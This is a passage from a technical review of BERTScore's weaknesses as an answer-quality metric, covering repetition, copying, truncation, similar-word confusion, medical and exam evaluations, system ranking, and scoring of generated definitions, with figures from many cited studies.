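$$P_B = \frac{2(0.96) + 3(0.90) + 0.82}{6} = 0.907 \qquad R_B = \frac{2(0.96) + 3(0.90) + 4(0.82)}{9} = 0.878$$

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
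| A (empty) | 0.960 | 0.882 | 0.919 |
| B (correct) | 0.907 | 0.878 | 0.892 |
| C (correct, with the term) | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.914 |

Adding "osmosis is" raises the correct answer's score by 0.022 but explains nothing more, and the empty answer still scores highest. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 would keep this order and give 0.53 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.50 for C. Under the same assumptions, the single word "osmosis" scores 0.893 before rescaling, just above B.

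A omits "movement", "water" and "membrane", which are most of the explanation. Because even unrelated words have a similarity of 0.82, each missing word lowers recall by only 0.14 of that word's share. Together, the five missing words lower A's recall by less than 0.08. B's precision is lower because of its paraphrases and the word "thin", a correct detail that the reference omits.

The order depends on the assumptions. This table changes them one at a time and shows the F1 of each candidate.

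| Change | A (empty) | B (correct) | C (correct, with the term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.919 | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| The two extra uses of "osmosis" in A match at only 0.82 | 0.898 | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| "Is", "the", "of" and "a" match their own copies at 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Unrelated words have a similarity of 0 | 0.591 | 0.616 | 0.769 |

In the second row, the extra copies of "osmosis" count as unrelated words. A falls behind C but still beats B, although its lead over B shrinks from 0.027 to 0.006. Most of that lead therefore depends on the repeated words getting a good match. When they do, A scores 0.919, the same as it would without them, even though they make up a third of the answer. The third row allows for the shifting vectors of function words that Ethayarajh found. C again beats A, and B remains last. Both correct answers come first only in the last row, which suggests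 that the high floor causes much of the misranking.

A real model would give each pair of words its own similarity, which would change with the rest of the sentence. The example shows that BERTScore can rank an empty answer above a correct one, but not how often this happens.

### Looped text

Experiments with looped text show that repetition changes an answer's BERTScore. If word similarities stayed fixed, adding "of osmosis" to answer A twenty more times would leave its F1 at 0.919, because every new word would match at 0.96.

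Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, damaged copies of 2,000 English news texts and scored them against the originals. In the repetition test, they repeated a sequence from the end of a sentence. In their example, a sentence about a footballer ends "and in great form", followed by the same four words more than a dozen times. At the highest level of damage, they repeated the sequence as many times as the original sentence had tokens. In another test, they swapped words until the order was essentially random.

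The table gives the scores at the highest level of damage. NUBIA combines three language models, and Mark-Evaluate uses a method that biologists developed to estimate the size of animal populations. Because both run slowly, Koch and colleagues tested them on only 50 texts.

| Metric | Looped ending | Random word order |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, rescaled | 0 | above 0.2 |
| Mark-Evaluate | 0.06 | 0.01 |
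| MoverScore | about 0.2 | above 0.2 |
| BLEU | about 0.2 | almost 0 |
| NUBIA | 0.52 | above 0.4 |
| BLEURT | 0.76 | above 0.4 |

BERTScore fell steadily as the loop grew longer, with or without idf weighting. The scores are rescaled so that zero is about what a random sentence would get, and a sentence followed by a long loop scored about that low. A BLEU score of zero means no overlap at all, so the table doesn't show that BERTScore is stricter than BLEU.

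The looped text contains the whole original sentence in the right order, and every word it repeats is in the reference. If the words' vectors had not changed, precision and recall would both have stayed close to 1. The scrambled text also contains every word of the original, but its score fell by more than half. In both texts, the surrounding words must have changed the vectors a great deal. Koch and colleagues report a single BERTScore for each text, so it is unclear whether the loop also changed the vectors of the intact sentence before it or only made the repeated words match badly.

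BLEURT barely penalized the loops. Its score settled near 0.76 at the second level and stayed there as the loops grew longer. Koch and colleagues call this alarming but don't identify the cause. One possible cause is BLEURT's training. Its developers trained it on artificially altered sentences before training it on human ratings. The alterations that Koch and colleagues mention include missing words, words replaced by a language model and sentences translated into another language and back, but not loops.

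Every candidate in this experiment starts out identical to its reference, so its score is already at the maximum and no damage could raise it. The experiment shows that long loops lower the score sharply, but it can't show whether repetition would raise the score of a mediocre answer. It also included no human ratings. People would presumably rate a looped sentence as bad, though perhaps not as bad as an unrelated one. When Koch and colleagues negated a sentence instead, BERTScore stayed at 0.81 or higher, so looping a sentence lowered the score far more than reversing its meaning.

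*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a more realistic starting point. The candidates were good texts written by people, and the references were other people's versions. For translation, the researchers used 1,000 German sentences with two English translations each. For summarisation, they used 100 news articles, with the published summary as the candidate and ten newly written summaries as references. They then added the same kind of fault to every candidate. A metric failed the test if the faulty texts' average score was at least as high as that of the originals.

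The repetition test added 10, 20 or 30 copies of a text's last four tokens. BERTScore passed, although the paper doesn't report how far its score fell. Every version of BARTScore failed. The table shows results for one BARTScore version on the summaries and for BLEURT on the translations. Higher scores are better for both metrics.

| Copies added | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | −2.984 | −2.684 | −2.463 | −2.351 |
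| BLEURT | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

BARTScore rises because it measures the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the model assigns a high probability to further repeats, so each one raises the average probability per word. Two other metrics based on probability failed for the same reason. BERTScore doesn't use the probability of the text. BLEURT passed by this standard, but its score slowly rose again as the repeats increased, which fits the plateau that Koch and colleagues found.

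He et al. tested BERTScore and other metrics for translation and summarisation on random strings of common phrases, such as "in the middle of" followed by "as part of the", and found no problem with any of them. To expose a problem, the strings had to score higher than good human writing. The phrase "the the" passed an easier test, outscoring the output of a weak brain decoder.

### Copying a source

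A system asked to summarise an article can return the whole article instead. He et al. tested this on the same 100 articles. One of their BERTScores is negative, which shows that the scores are rescaled.

| BERTScore | Human summary | Copied article |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
| F1 | 0.223 | 0.065 |

Submitting the whole article as its own summary raised BERTScore's recall, because an article contains nearly everything that a summary of it mentions. But the article also contains much that the summary leaves out, which lowered precision below that of random sentences. F1 fell by more than two thirds. The other metrics guarded less well against copying, which raised the F-measure of BARTScore and the overall score of UniEval, a metric based on a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about the text.

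The drop in F1 would be easy to miss in raw scores. If the baseline is 0.83, the raw scores are about 0.87 for the human summaries and 0.84 for the copied article. After rescaling, the human summaries score only 0.223, although each had ten references to match.

Precision lowers the score of a copied source only if the source is much longer than the reference. In paraphrasing and text simplification, a system rewrites one sentence as another of about the same length, and the input already contains many of the words in any good output, so copying it can score well. Shen and colleagues point out that metrics such as BERTScore give a very high score to a "paraphrase" identical to its input, although a paraphrase has to use different words. This is most obvious when the metric compares the candidate with the input itself, since an exact copy then gets a perfect score.

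Despite this flaw, comparing candidates with the input worked better than comparing them with a reference. The correlation between BERTScore and human ratings rose from 0.387 to 0.449 on the Chinese data and from 0.368 to 0.373 on the Twitter data. Shen and colleagues attribute this to most candidates being closer in wording to the input than to the reference, since BERTScore is more reliable for texts with similar wording. Ordinary candidates rarely exploit the flaw, so BERTScore can correlate well with human ratings even if a system could learn to exploit it.

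Small language models do seem to get high scores by copying their input. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning and prompting as ways to get models with fewer than a billion parameters to simplify sentences. The fine-tuned models did best on SARI, a simplification metric based on which words a system adds, deletes and keeps. The prompted models often did better on BERTScore and on LENS, a metric trained on human ratings of simplifications. But with the prompts that scored highest on LENS, the models often left more than half of the sentences unchanged.

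This links copying more firmly to LENS than to BERTScore, because Cohen and colleagues used LENS to choose the prompts. They also found high BERTScores with little copying, particularly from Pegasus and ProphetNet, two models originally trained to summarise. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a system copied. People who compared the outputs preferred those of the trained models overall, but Cohen and colleagues had removed the copies beforehand. They also report the share of outputs identical to the input, which measures copying directly and takes very little computation.

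Similarity scores based on sentence embeddings also reward copying. In *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification*, Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego (2024) asked models to rewrite difficult English sentences for learners at a given level, and measured how similar each result was to the original. A program that copied every sentence scored 100. Flan-T5-XL, which copied about 30% of them, scored 97, and GPT-4-Turbo, which copied none, scored 77. Yet GPT-4-Turbo came within one level of the target for 52% of sentences, compared with 28% for Flan-T5-XL and 24% for plain copying.

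When a system copies text to answer a question, the effect on BERTScore depends on what it copies. Copying a long passage that contains the answer should lower precision, as it did with the news articles. Copying a single sentence that resembles the reference should raise both precision and recall. That sentence may be a good answer, because answering a question, unlike paraphrasing, doesn't usually require new wording. Copying the question is the worrying case, because it answers nothing but could still score well, since its words are likely to recur in the reference.

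### Leaving words out

Very short answers gain from the opposite weakness. He and colleagues cut progressively more off the ends of the human summaries and compared the scores. Recall correctly fell because the shortened summaries no longer covered everything in the references. But precision rose enough to offset this, so F1 did not fall even though the text stopped mid-sentence.

Different people's summaries of an article may resemble each other most at the beginning. Cutting off the end would then remove the words with the worst matches and raise the average match score of the remaining words. BERTScore passed the same test on the translated sentences, where the candidates and references differed by only a few words. Nearly every word removed had a good match, so removing it raised precision very little.

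The osmosis example shows the same pattern as the summaries. The first two words of answer C, "osmosis is", have an F1 of 0.902 on their own under the original assumptions. That is below the full sentence's 0.914 but above the 0.892 of answer B, which is complete and correct. Two people who define the same term are likely to start with that term and then choose different words, so a definition most easily matches its reference at the beginning.

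He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight in the combined score. Reporting all three is better. More weight on recall would catch the shortened summaries, but recall also rose when they submitted the whole article.

### Which claim about repetition holds up

Looped text got lower BERTScores in both experiments, which used different models and different kinds of candidate, so the claim that BERTScore rewards repetition is false for loops. People who make the general claim may be thinking of metrics like BARTScore, which do reward repetition.

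An answer usually scores higher if it contains words from the reference, including the term it is supposed to explain, even if it says nothing about that term. The gain comes almost entirely from the first mention. In the osmosis example, putting "osmosis" in front of answer B raises F1 by 0.012. Precision rises because the new word has a good match in the reference, and recall rises because the reference's "osmosis" now has a good match in the answer. Putting a second "osmosis" in front of answer C adds only 0.002, because the reference's "osmosis" already has its match and only precision can still rise. Even this small gain depends on the extra copy not changing the other vectors, and the experiments with loops suggest that it may change them.

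The size of the effect in real answers is unknown. Koch and colleagues repeated the endings of news sentences, and He and colleagues did the same with summaries and translations. Neither group scored short answers with and without the term from the question. This would be easy to test by adding or removing the term in correct and empty answers to the same questions and counting how often the empty answer scores higher.

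## Similarity, relevance and correctness

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". An answer can resemble the reference but be on a different topic, be on the same topic but not address the question, or address the question but be incorrect.

| Answer | Reference words it contains | On topic | Relevant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
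| "The capital of Austria is Vienna" | 4 of 6 | no | no | no |
| "Australia's capital is a planned city" | 3 of 6 | yes | no | no |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | 5 of 6 | yes | yes | no |
| "Canberra" | 1 of 6 | yes | yes | yes |

The only correct answer shares the fewest words with the reference. Most of the reference's words come from the question, so a wrong answer can easily contain them too. Only "Canberra" answers the question, and without idf weighting it counts for one sixth of the score. If the other five words match at 0.98 and "Sydney" matches at only 0.82, as an unrelated word would, the wrong answer still gets a precision of 0.953.

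### From a high score to a good answer

Anyone who takes a high BERTScore as a sign of a good answer relies on three premises:

1. The reference represents what a good answer says.
2. The candidate resembles the reference.
3. The resemblance lies in what makes the reference good.

BERTScore measures only the resemblance, and its raw scores need careful interpretation, since answers to the wrong question averaged about 84% in tests by Krishnappa and colleagues. Whoever writes or picks the reference has to make sure it is good. The calculation does not check the third premise, and most known failures occur there, because two answers can share their topic, style and nearly all their words but differ in the one fact that matters.

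BERTScore is good at detecting a shared subject. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) compared human reviews of scientific papers with reviews written by language models. For every paper, the human review had a higher BERTScore with a model's review of the same paper than with reviews of other papers. But two reviews of the same paper can reach opposite verdicts, and this test does not show whether BERTScore would reflect the disagreement.

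### Shared topics and shared information

In *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2021) examined how much of a summary's BERTScore comes from information it shares with the reference. Their example uses the reference "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". "Nadal lost to Federer" gives some of the same information, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" is on the same topic but gives different information.

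Because BERTScore and the single-word version of ROUGE both add up matches between tokens, Deutsch and Roth could calculate what share of each metric's total came from matches between phrases with the same meaning. They identified those phrases from existing Pyramid Method annotations, in which experts mark every unit of meaning in a set of summaries and where it recurs. The summaries came from a 2008 competition in which 58 systems summarised 48 sets of about ten documents each. Each set had four reference summaries.

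On average, matches between phrases with the same meaning made up 15% of a summary's BERTScore and 25% of its ROUGE score. They made up less than a quarter of BERTScore for 83% of the summaries, and never more than half.

BERTScore's share is low partly because even its poor matches add to the total, whereas ROUGE leaves out words that have no exact match. Summary quality also affects the share, because any metric will give a low share to a summary that has little information in common with its reference. But a metric based on answering questions reached 42% on the same summaries, so they had more information in common with their references than BERTScore's 15% suggests.

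Deutsch and Roth also sorted the matches by grammar, which doesn't require experts. They counted matching nouns, names, verbs and similar words as signs of a shared topic. They counted a verb match as shared information only if the verb's subject, object or both also matched. Another group was stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "of". The table gives each group's share of the score in percent, for the competition summaries and for newer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A match can belong to more than one group, so the columns don't add up to 100.

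| Type of match | BERTScore, 2008 | BERTScore, news | ROUGE, 2008 | ROUGE, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared topic | 57.9 | 59.2 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| Stopwords | 32.4 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 48.4 |
| Shared information | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

The 0.9% probably underestimates the shared information. For example, "the Turkish journalist" gives the journalist's nationality but counts only as topic because it contains no verb. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge this problem but doubt that fixing it would change the result much. The 15% based on expert annotations is a better estimate but still small.

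They also compared BERTScore with the Pyramid Score, which experts calculate from the shared units of meaning alone. Across individual summaries, BERTScore's correlation with the Pyramid Score was 0.59, the same as ROUGE's. Its correlation with ROUGE was higher, at 0.74. On these summaries, BERTScore's contextual embeddings measured shared information no better than ROUGE's word counts.

### Which errors lower the score

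Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested which translation errors BERTScore detects. One of their datasets contains German sentences with an English machine translation that has errors, a version in which someone corrected those errors, and an independent translation. They ran two tests:

- With the independent translation as the reference, the corrected version should score higher than the faulty one.
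- With the corrected version as the reference, the independent translation should score higher than the faulty one.

The second test is much harder because the faulty translation shares most of its wording with the reference. The table shows the percentage of cases in which BERTScore gave the correct translation the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Error in the machine translation | Independent translation as reference | Corrected version as reference |
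|---|---|---|
| Untranslated word | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| Wrong word | 98.2 | 46.2 |
| Missing word | 97.0 | 46.3 |
| Wrong word order | 97.0 | 44.4 |
| Wrong inflection | 100.0 | 50.0 |

BERTScore detected nearly every error when both candidates were worded differently from the reference. When the faulty candidate was worded like the reference, BERTScore did no better than guessing on every type of error except untranslated words. It did better when a sentence contained more errors. BLEU did worse than BERTScore, scoring below 50% in every category of the easier test and below 13% in the harder one.

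A wrong answer can easily be worded more like the reference than a correct answer is. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differs from its reference only in the name of the city, while a correct answer from another system may be worded quite differently.

Another dataset groups sentences by the linguistic difficulty they pose. BERTScore had to score a second good translation above one or two bad ones, and did so in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It was right in every case involving an ambiguous word, where the bad translation tends to contain an obviously wrong word. It was right in 85.7% of cases for names and technical terms, 42.9% for function words and 40.0% for punctuation. In one example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?" and a bad translation is "You're crazy, or?".

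These percentages are rough because some categories may contain as few as five sentences. Most sentences had two bad translations, and both had to score lower, so guessing would succeed about 38% of the time on average. BERTScore's results for function words and punctuation were close to this rate.

Hanna and Bojar also used essays by learners of English, which several people had corrected independently. They compared sentences that still contained one to five errors with another person's corrected version. On average, sentences with errors had a lower BERTScore than fully corrected ones, and the score fell as the number of errors rose. But sentences with five errors still had an average rescaled score of 0.812, whereas two correct translations of the same German sentence, in the dataset with corrected machine translations, averaged only 0.587. The datasets differ in other ways, but the comparison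 suggests that similar wording can raise the score by more than several errors lower it.

#### Errors that replace one word with a similar one

Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore can detect differences in important content words, but whether it does depends on which word replaces which. The table shows, in shortened form, the confusion of German with English and four other cases from the 560 translations that Zhang and colleagues ranked. Rank 1 is the translation most similar to its reference.

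| Reference | Translation | Rank by people | Rank by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| lack of knowledge of the German language | lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 |
| closed the border on Monday night | closed it in the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 |
| car still running in the driveway | car still in the driveway | 299 | 49 |
| the majority of staff are men | the men predominate among the staff | 77 | 525 |
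| multiple variables at play | several variables play a role | 30 | 446 |

People rated the translation with the wrong language among the three worst of 560, but BERTScore placed it in the top quarter, far above two correct translations that used different words. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases because BERTScore and people disagreed strongly about them, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

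"German" and "English" fit many of the same gaps in a text, as do "Monday" and "Tuesday". This is probably why a model trained to predict hidden words gives them similar vectors. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings but are different answers. In that work, counting shared words worked better than BERTScore for comparing two instructions.

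Similar vectors are a particular problem for factual questions. A wrong answer to "Which city?" or "Which year?" is usually another city or year, so the language model is likely to produce a vector for it that is close to the right answer's.

### False conclusions in medicine

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, tested language models on a task where small differences in wording can reverse the meaning. They gave each model the title of a published meta-analysis, which combines the results of several medical studies, along with the abstracts of those studies, and asked for a conclusion. They compared this conclusion with the published one for 81 meta-analyses.

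They repeated the test after reversing the factual claims in every abstract. All the tested models turned the false claims into coherent false conclusions instead of flagging the problem. The table gives the BERTScore F1 of each model's conclusions and their average rating from three LLM judges on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | BERTScore, sound evidence | BERTScore, negated evidence | Judges, sound evidence | Judges, negated evidence |
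|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

Gemini's BERTScore fell by 0.010, which is less than the standard error of either figure. The test also included two more versions of Qwen3 8B. For five of the seven models, conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher than those from sound evidence.

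Negation is only part of the explanation. BERTScore also failed to distinguish conclusions based on the abstracts from those that models wrote without evidence, which scored between 0.830 and 0.850. The judges rated the conclusions written without evidence lower for every model. All of these BERTScores are close to what BERTScore's default model gives unrelated English text, so the metric had little room to show a difference.

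Ha and colleagues checked the judges against nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science. The correlations were between 0.65 and 0.81, but the check covered two models and did not include conclusions drawn from negated evidence. The BERTScores would be worrying even without the judges, because the researchers knew that they had reversed the evidence.

### Wrong answers in Greek exams

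Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, gave four language models questions from Greek school and university entrance exams. They scored the open-ended answers with BERTScore and with an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B, told to mark like a strict examiner. KriKri-8B is a version of Llama-8B with additional training on Greek. The figures are percentages.

| Model | School exams, BERTScore | School exams, judge | University exams, BERTScore | University exams, judge |
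|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.29 | 84.21 | 63.86 | 75.49 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.36 | 83.46 | 66.88 | 74.01 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.31 | 69.93 | 64.77 | 59.33 |
| Llama-8B | 67.11 | 45.48 | 65.68 | 30.81 |

On the university exams, Llama-8B got 65.68% from BERTScore and 30.81% from the judge. Kyriazi and colleagues describe this as BERTScore over-reporting the model's performance. However, the two numbers are on different scales, and a BERTScore of 65.68% does not mean that about two thirds of the answers were right. Comparing how BERTScore and the judge rank the models is more informative. They ranked all four in the same order on the school exams, but on the university exams BERTScore placed the judge's best model last and the judge's worst model second.

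Kyriazi and colleagues found that the judge can be wrong too, sometimes giving a quarter of the marks for effort when the answer was incorrect. It also belongs to the same model family as one of the models it graded. But the university exams also included multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which need no judge. Llama-8B answered 49.48% of those correctly, KriKri-8B 56.74%, Qwen3-32B 66.06% and Gemma-4-26B 72.54%. These results also put Llama last and Qwen well ahead of it, so BERTScore's ranking of the models on the open-ended answers is probably wrong.

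One completely wrong solution to a school mathematics problem got a BERTScore of 0.70, slightly above the average for mathematics answers from three of the four models, but the judge gave it zero. A wrong solution can use the same terms and notation as the right one, and an error in one number changes few tokens.

### When several different answers are good

Some questions have many good answers, and one reference can't represent them all. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe". Two correct answers can have no cities in common. For such questions, a low score is poor evidence that an answer is bad.

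BERTScore's tendency to treat similar words as close would help with this question. "Paris, Rome and Oslo" would probably score fairly high against "Berlin, Madrid and Lisbon", because all six are city names. But the wrong answer "Paris, Rome and Tokyo" would probably score about as high.

Yotkova and colleagues sorted answers into eight classes, from exact matches to answers that contradict the reference. They ranked different but equally correct answers alongside exact matches, followed by correct answers with accurate extra detail, partial answers, correct answers with false additions, and wrong answers. They then took pairs of answers from different classes and checked whether each metric gave the better answer a higher score. BERTScore did so in 56.18% of pairs, ROUGE-L in 55.35% and BLEU in 51.57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

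Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that the order of neighbouring classes is partly a matter of taste. Someone may reasonably prefer a short partial answer to a complete one with unrequested detail. A language model also helped write and label the 8,827 answers, although people who relabelled 1,638 of them largely agreed with its labels. These choices may affect the exact figure, but a metric that measured correctness well should be further from 50%.

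A reference can also be worse than the answer it is used to score. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) examined cases where GPT-4o corrected a sentence differently from the reference. GPT-4o's correction was better in 35.61% of these cases, the two were equally valid in 38.15%, and the reference was better in 26.24%. Most of the differences that a reference-based metric would penalise were therefore not mistakes.

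Adding references covers more of the good answers, but it also raises the scores of unrelated answers, and a wrong answer can still resemble one of the references.

### Ranking systems instead of answers

Errors on single answers may cancel out over a whole test set, so BERTScore could still be useful for comparing systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of research on such metrics, notes that they generally agree with human ratings better for whole systems than for single sentences. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, BERTScore's F1 correlated with human ratings at 0.999 for German-to-English systems and 0.988 for Chinese-to-English systems. The rank correlations for single sentences were far lower, at 0.550 and 0.264. The system and sentence figures are different kinds of correlation, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

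*DiffScore* (2026) reports a similar result for single sentences from a 2019 competition, with an average rank correlation of 0.343 over seven languages. If there are no ties, BERTScore ranks two translations in the same order as people do roughly 67% of the time. That is too unreliable for grading one answer, but it can be enough for comparing two systems on thousands of sentences.

Suppose system A is better than system B, and its scores are higher by 0.2 standard deviations on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random answer from A scores higher than a random answer from B only 56% of the time. Now average 1,000 independent answers from each system. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

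$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.045$$

standard deviations. The true difference is more than four times that, so A's average will almost certainly be higher.

This works only if the errors are random. Suppose B is the better system by the same 0.2 standard deviations, but its answers are longer, and the extra length lowers their BERTScore by 0.4. A will then score 0.2 higher, and testing more answers will only make the wrong result look more certain.

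In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, some models ranked very differently on factual correctness and BERTScore. GPT-OSS 120B ranked 2nd on correctness but 29th on BERTScore, and Mistral Large 3 ranked 1st on correctness but 16th on BERTScore. BERTScore tended to fall as answers became longer relative to the reference (a correlation of −0.37), while factual correctness was almost unrelated to length. Some of this penalty may be deserved, since the task was to write summaries and a long summary can be accurate but still poor. But BERTScore would have been a bad way to choose the most accurate model.

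BERTScore sometimes ranks systems usefully outside translation. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 configurations of systems that continue a story and found a rank correlation of 0.704 between BERTScore and an LLM judge. On a ten-point scale, BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08, while the judge's scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. A metric with a narrow range can still rank systems well if the small differences are consistent.

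A metric that mostly measures shared topics can still rank systems correctly if the better systems also cover the right topics better. This was evidently true of the systems of 2008. Deutsch and Roth counted only the ROUGE matches within noun phrases, which capture the topic but little of what a summary says about it. When whole systems were compared, this version had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.80 for ordinary ROUGE. The link between quality and topic coverage may be weaker for current language models, which rarely stray from the subject. If all the systems in a comparison stay on topic, they differ mainly in what they say about it, and a measure of topic is much less useful for ranking them.

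Choosing the best system is also harder than ranking good and bad ones. Zhang and colleagues created thousands of artificial translation systems by randomly mixing the output of real ones. They repeatedly drew 100 of these and checked whether the one with the highest BERTScore was also the one people rated highest. It was 82% of the time for German into English and 67% for Chinese, but 18% for Czech and 14% for Turkish. BLEU did slightly worse in all four cases. A random guess would be right 1% of the time, so BERTScore was useful even for Turkish, though the system it ranked first was usually not the best one.

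## Why definitions are a hard case

A definition usually gives the kind of thing a term refers to and then a feature that sets it apart from other things of that kind. In "A triangle is a plane figure with three straight sides", the kind is "plane figure" and the feature is "three straight sides". Changing "three" to "four" turns it into a definition of a quadrilateral. A circular definition explains a term using the term itself, so it helps only readers who already know the term.

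Definitions are also short. *VCDM* (Reid, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo, 2020) reports an average length of 11.6 words for definitions from an English dictionary and about 8 for those from a French one. In an eight-word reference, each word counts for one eighth of BERTScore's recall, even a word that the whole meaning depends on. When people answer in full sentences, part of that short text is an opening such as "X is a", which good and bad answers share.

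Short references cause a different problem for BLEU. A reference with fewer than four words contains no four-word sequence to match, so the ordinary BLEU score is zero. *Semeval-2022 Task 1* (2022), a competition in writing definitions, had to adjust the formula for this reason, but BERTScore needs no such adjustment.

An answer to "What is X?" often repeats X, but a dictionary prints the term as a heading and normally leaves it out of the definition. When the reference omits the term, a circular answer gains less from repeating it because the reference contains no exact match. Most research on generated definitions uses dictionary entries as references, so its results may understate how well circular answers score against full-sentence references.

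### Four answers to one question

Suppose the question is "What is a barometer?" and the reference is "A barometer is an instrument that measures air pressure". The table shows the number of exact word matches between the reference and each of four possible answers.

| Answer | Quality | Answer's words found in the reference | Reference's words found in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A barometer is an instrument that takes barometer readings" | circular | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
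| "A barometer is an instrument that measures air temperature" | right kind, wrong feature | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| "A device that shows how heavily the atmosphere presses down" | correct, in different words | 2 of 10 | 2 of 9 |
| "A barometer is an instrument that measures air pressure, usually with a column of mercury or a sealed metal capsule" | correct, more specific | 11 of 20 | 9 of 9 |

The answer about temperature is probably the most misleading. Its first eight words match the reference's in the same order, so their vectors should be nearly the same. Even if "temperature" had no similarity to "pressure", recall would fall by only about a ninth. The actual drop is probably much smaller, because "air temperature" and "air pressure" often appear in the same weather reports.

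The circular answer matches the reference up to "that", and "takes" is fairly close to "measures". The answer has no exact match for "air" or "pressure", but "barometer" may be a reasonable substitute. A language model learns its vector for "barometer" from texts that often discuss air pressure, so the vector can reflect a connection that a reader who doesn't know the word can't learn from the answer.

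The answer about the atmosphere is correct but shares only the words "a" and "that" with the reference. "Device", "atmosphere" and "presses" should match related words fairly well, but "heavily" and "down" have no obvious match. The answer also omits "barometer", which the reference contains. It will probably get the lowest score of the four. Starting it with "A barometer is" would probably raise its score, as adding the term did in the osmosis example.

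The more specific answer contains the whole reference, so its recall should be very high, but its eleven extra words lower its precision. It would probably rank first by BERTScore recall but below the answer about temperature by precision. The order of the two answers by F1 is hard to predict without running the model.

Similar mistakes occur in practice. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Eurasian jay defined as "a bird of the Felidae family" (the cat family). Another definition, "a small bird", is true of a jay but also of thousands of other species.

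### Self-definition as the lowest grade

Researchers who build systems to write definitions have long known that comparing a system's output with a reference definition is an unreliable way to judge it. *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation* (2023) calls such methods inherently flawed and notes that researchers almost always add some human assessment. The scales used by human graders differ, particularly in how they treat circular definitions.

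Reid and colleagues had three people grade definitions from 1 to 5, using a scale from earlier work:

1. completely wrong, or a self-definition
2. the right topic but wrong information
3. correct but incomplete
4. small details missing
5. correct

The graders read definitions that three systems wrote for 100 words from an Oxford dictionary: LoG-CAD, an older system; one based on a fine-tuned BERT model; and VCDM, Reid and colleagues' system. The automatic scores below cover the whole Oxford test set.

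| System | Average human grade | BERTScore F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoG-CAD | 2.51 | 83.38 | 18.63 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 3.08 | 87.19 | 27.26 |
| VCDM | 3.31 | 87.27 | 27.38 |

BERTScore ranks the three systems in the same order as people do, but so does BLEU, and a random ranking of three systems would match the human one one time in six. The order of the top two is also uncertain, because their BERTScores differ by only 0.08 points and Reid and colleagues found a significant difference between their human grades in only one of two statistical tests. The last place of LoG-CAD is a firmer result, since people and both metrics agree on it.

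These averages reveal little about circular definitions. The lowest grade also covers definitions that are wrong, so it's impossible to tell how many definitions with that grade were circular. Reid and colleagues also don't report how well BERTScore agreed with the grades for individual definitions.

One of their examples shows how a circular definition can share wording with its reference. For the verb "present", as in presenting a woman in a certain way in a film, the reference is "To represent (someone or something) to others in a particular way". LoG-CAD produced "a person who is present in a particular way". This reuses the term and defines a person instead of an action, but it ends with the same four words as the reference.

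Another example is "Frankenstein" in the sense of something that harms its creator. LoG-CAD's definition described something ridiculous that a person says or does, and got a BERTScore F1 of 84.09. VCDM's described something extremely frightening and got 85.88. Reid and colleagues use the example to argue for BERTScore, because BLEU gave LoG-CAD's definition the higher score. But both definitions leave out the distinguishing feature, the harm to the creator. With the default English model, both scores would be only slightly above the average for random sentences.

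### Definitions built from the form of a word

Some definitions reuse part of the term and are still informative. "Obsolescence" can reasonably be defined as "the state of being obsolescent" if the reader knows the adjective. Segonne and Mickus (2023) found in *Definition Modeling* that a system can write many such definitions with little knowledge of meaning. The system splits a word into a base and a prefix or suffix, then puts the base into a standard phrase such as "the state of being" or "not".

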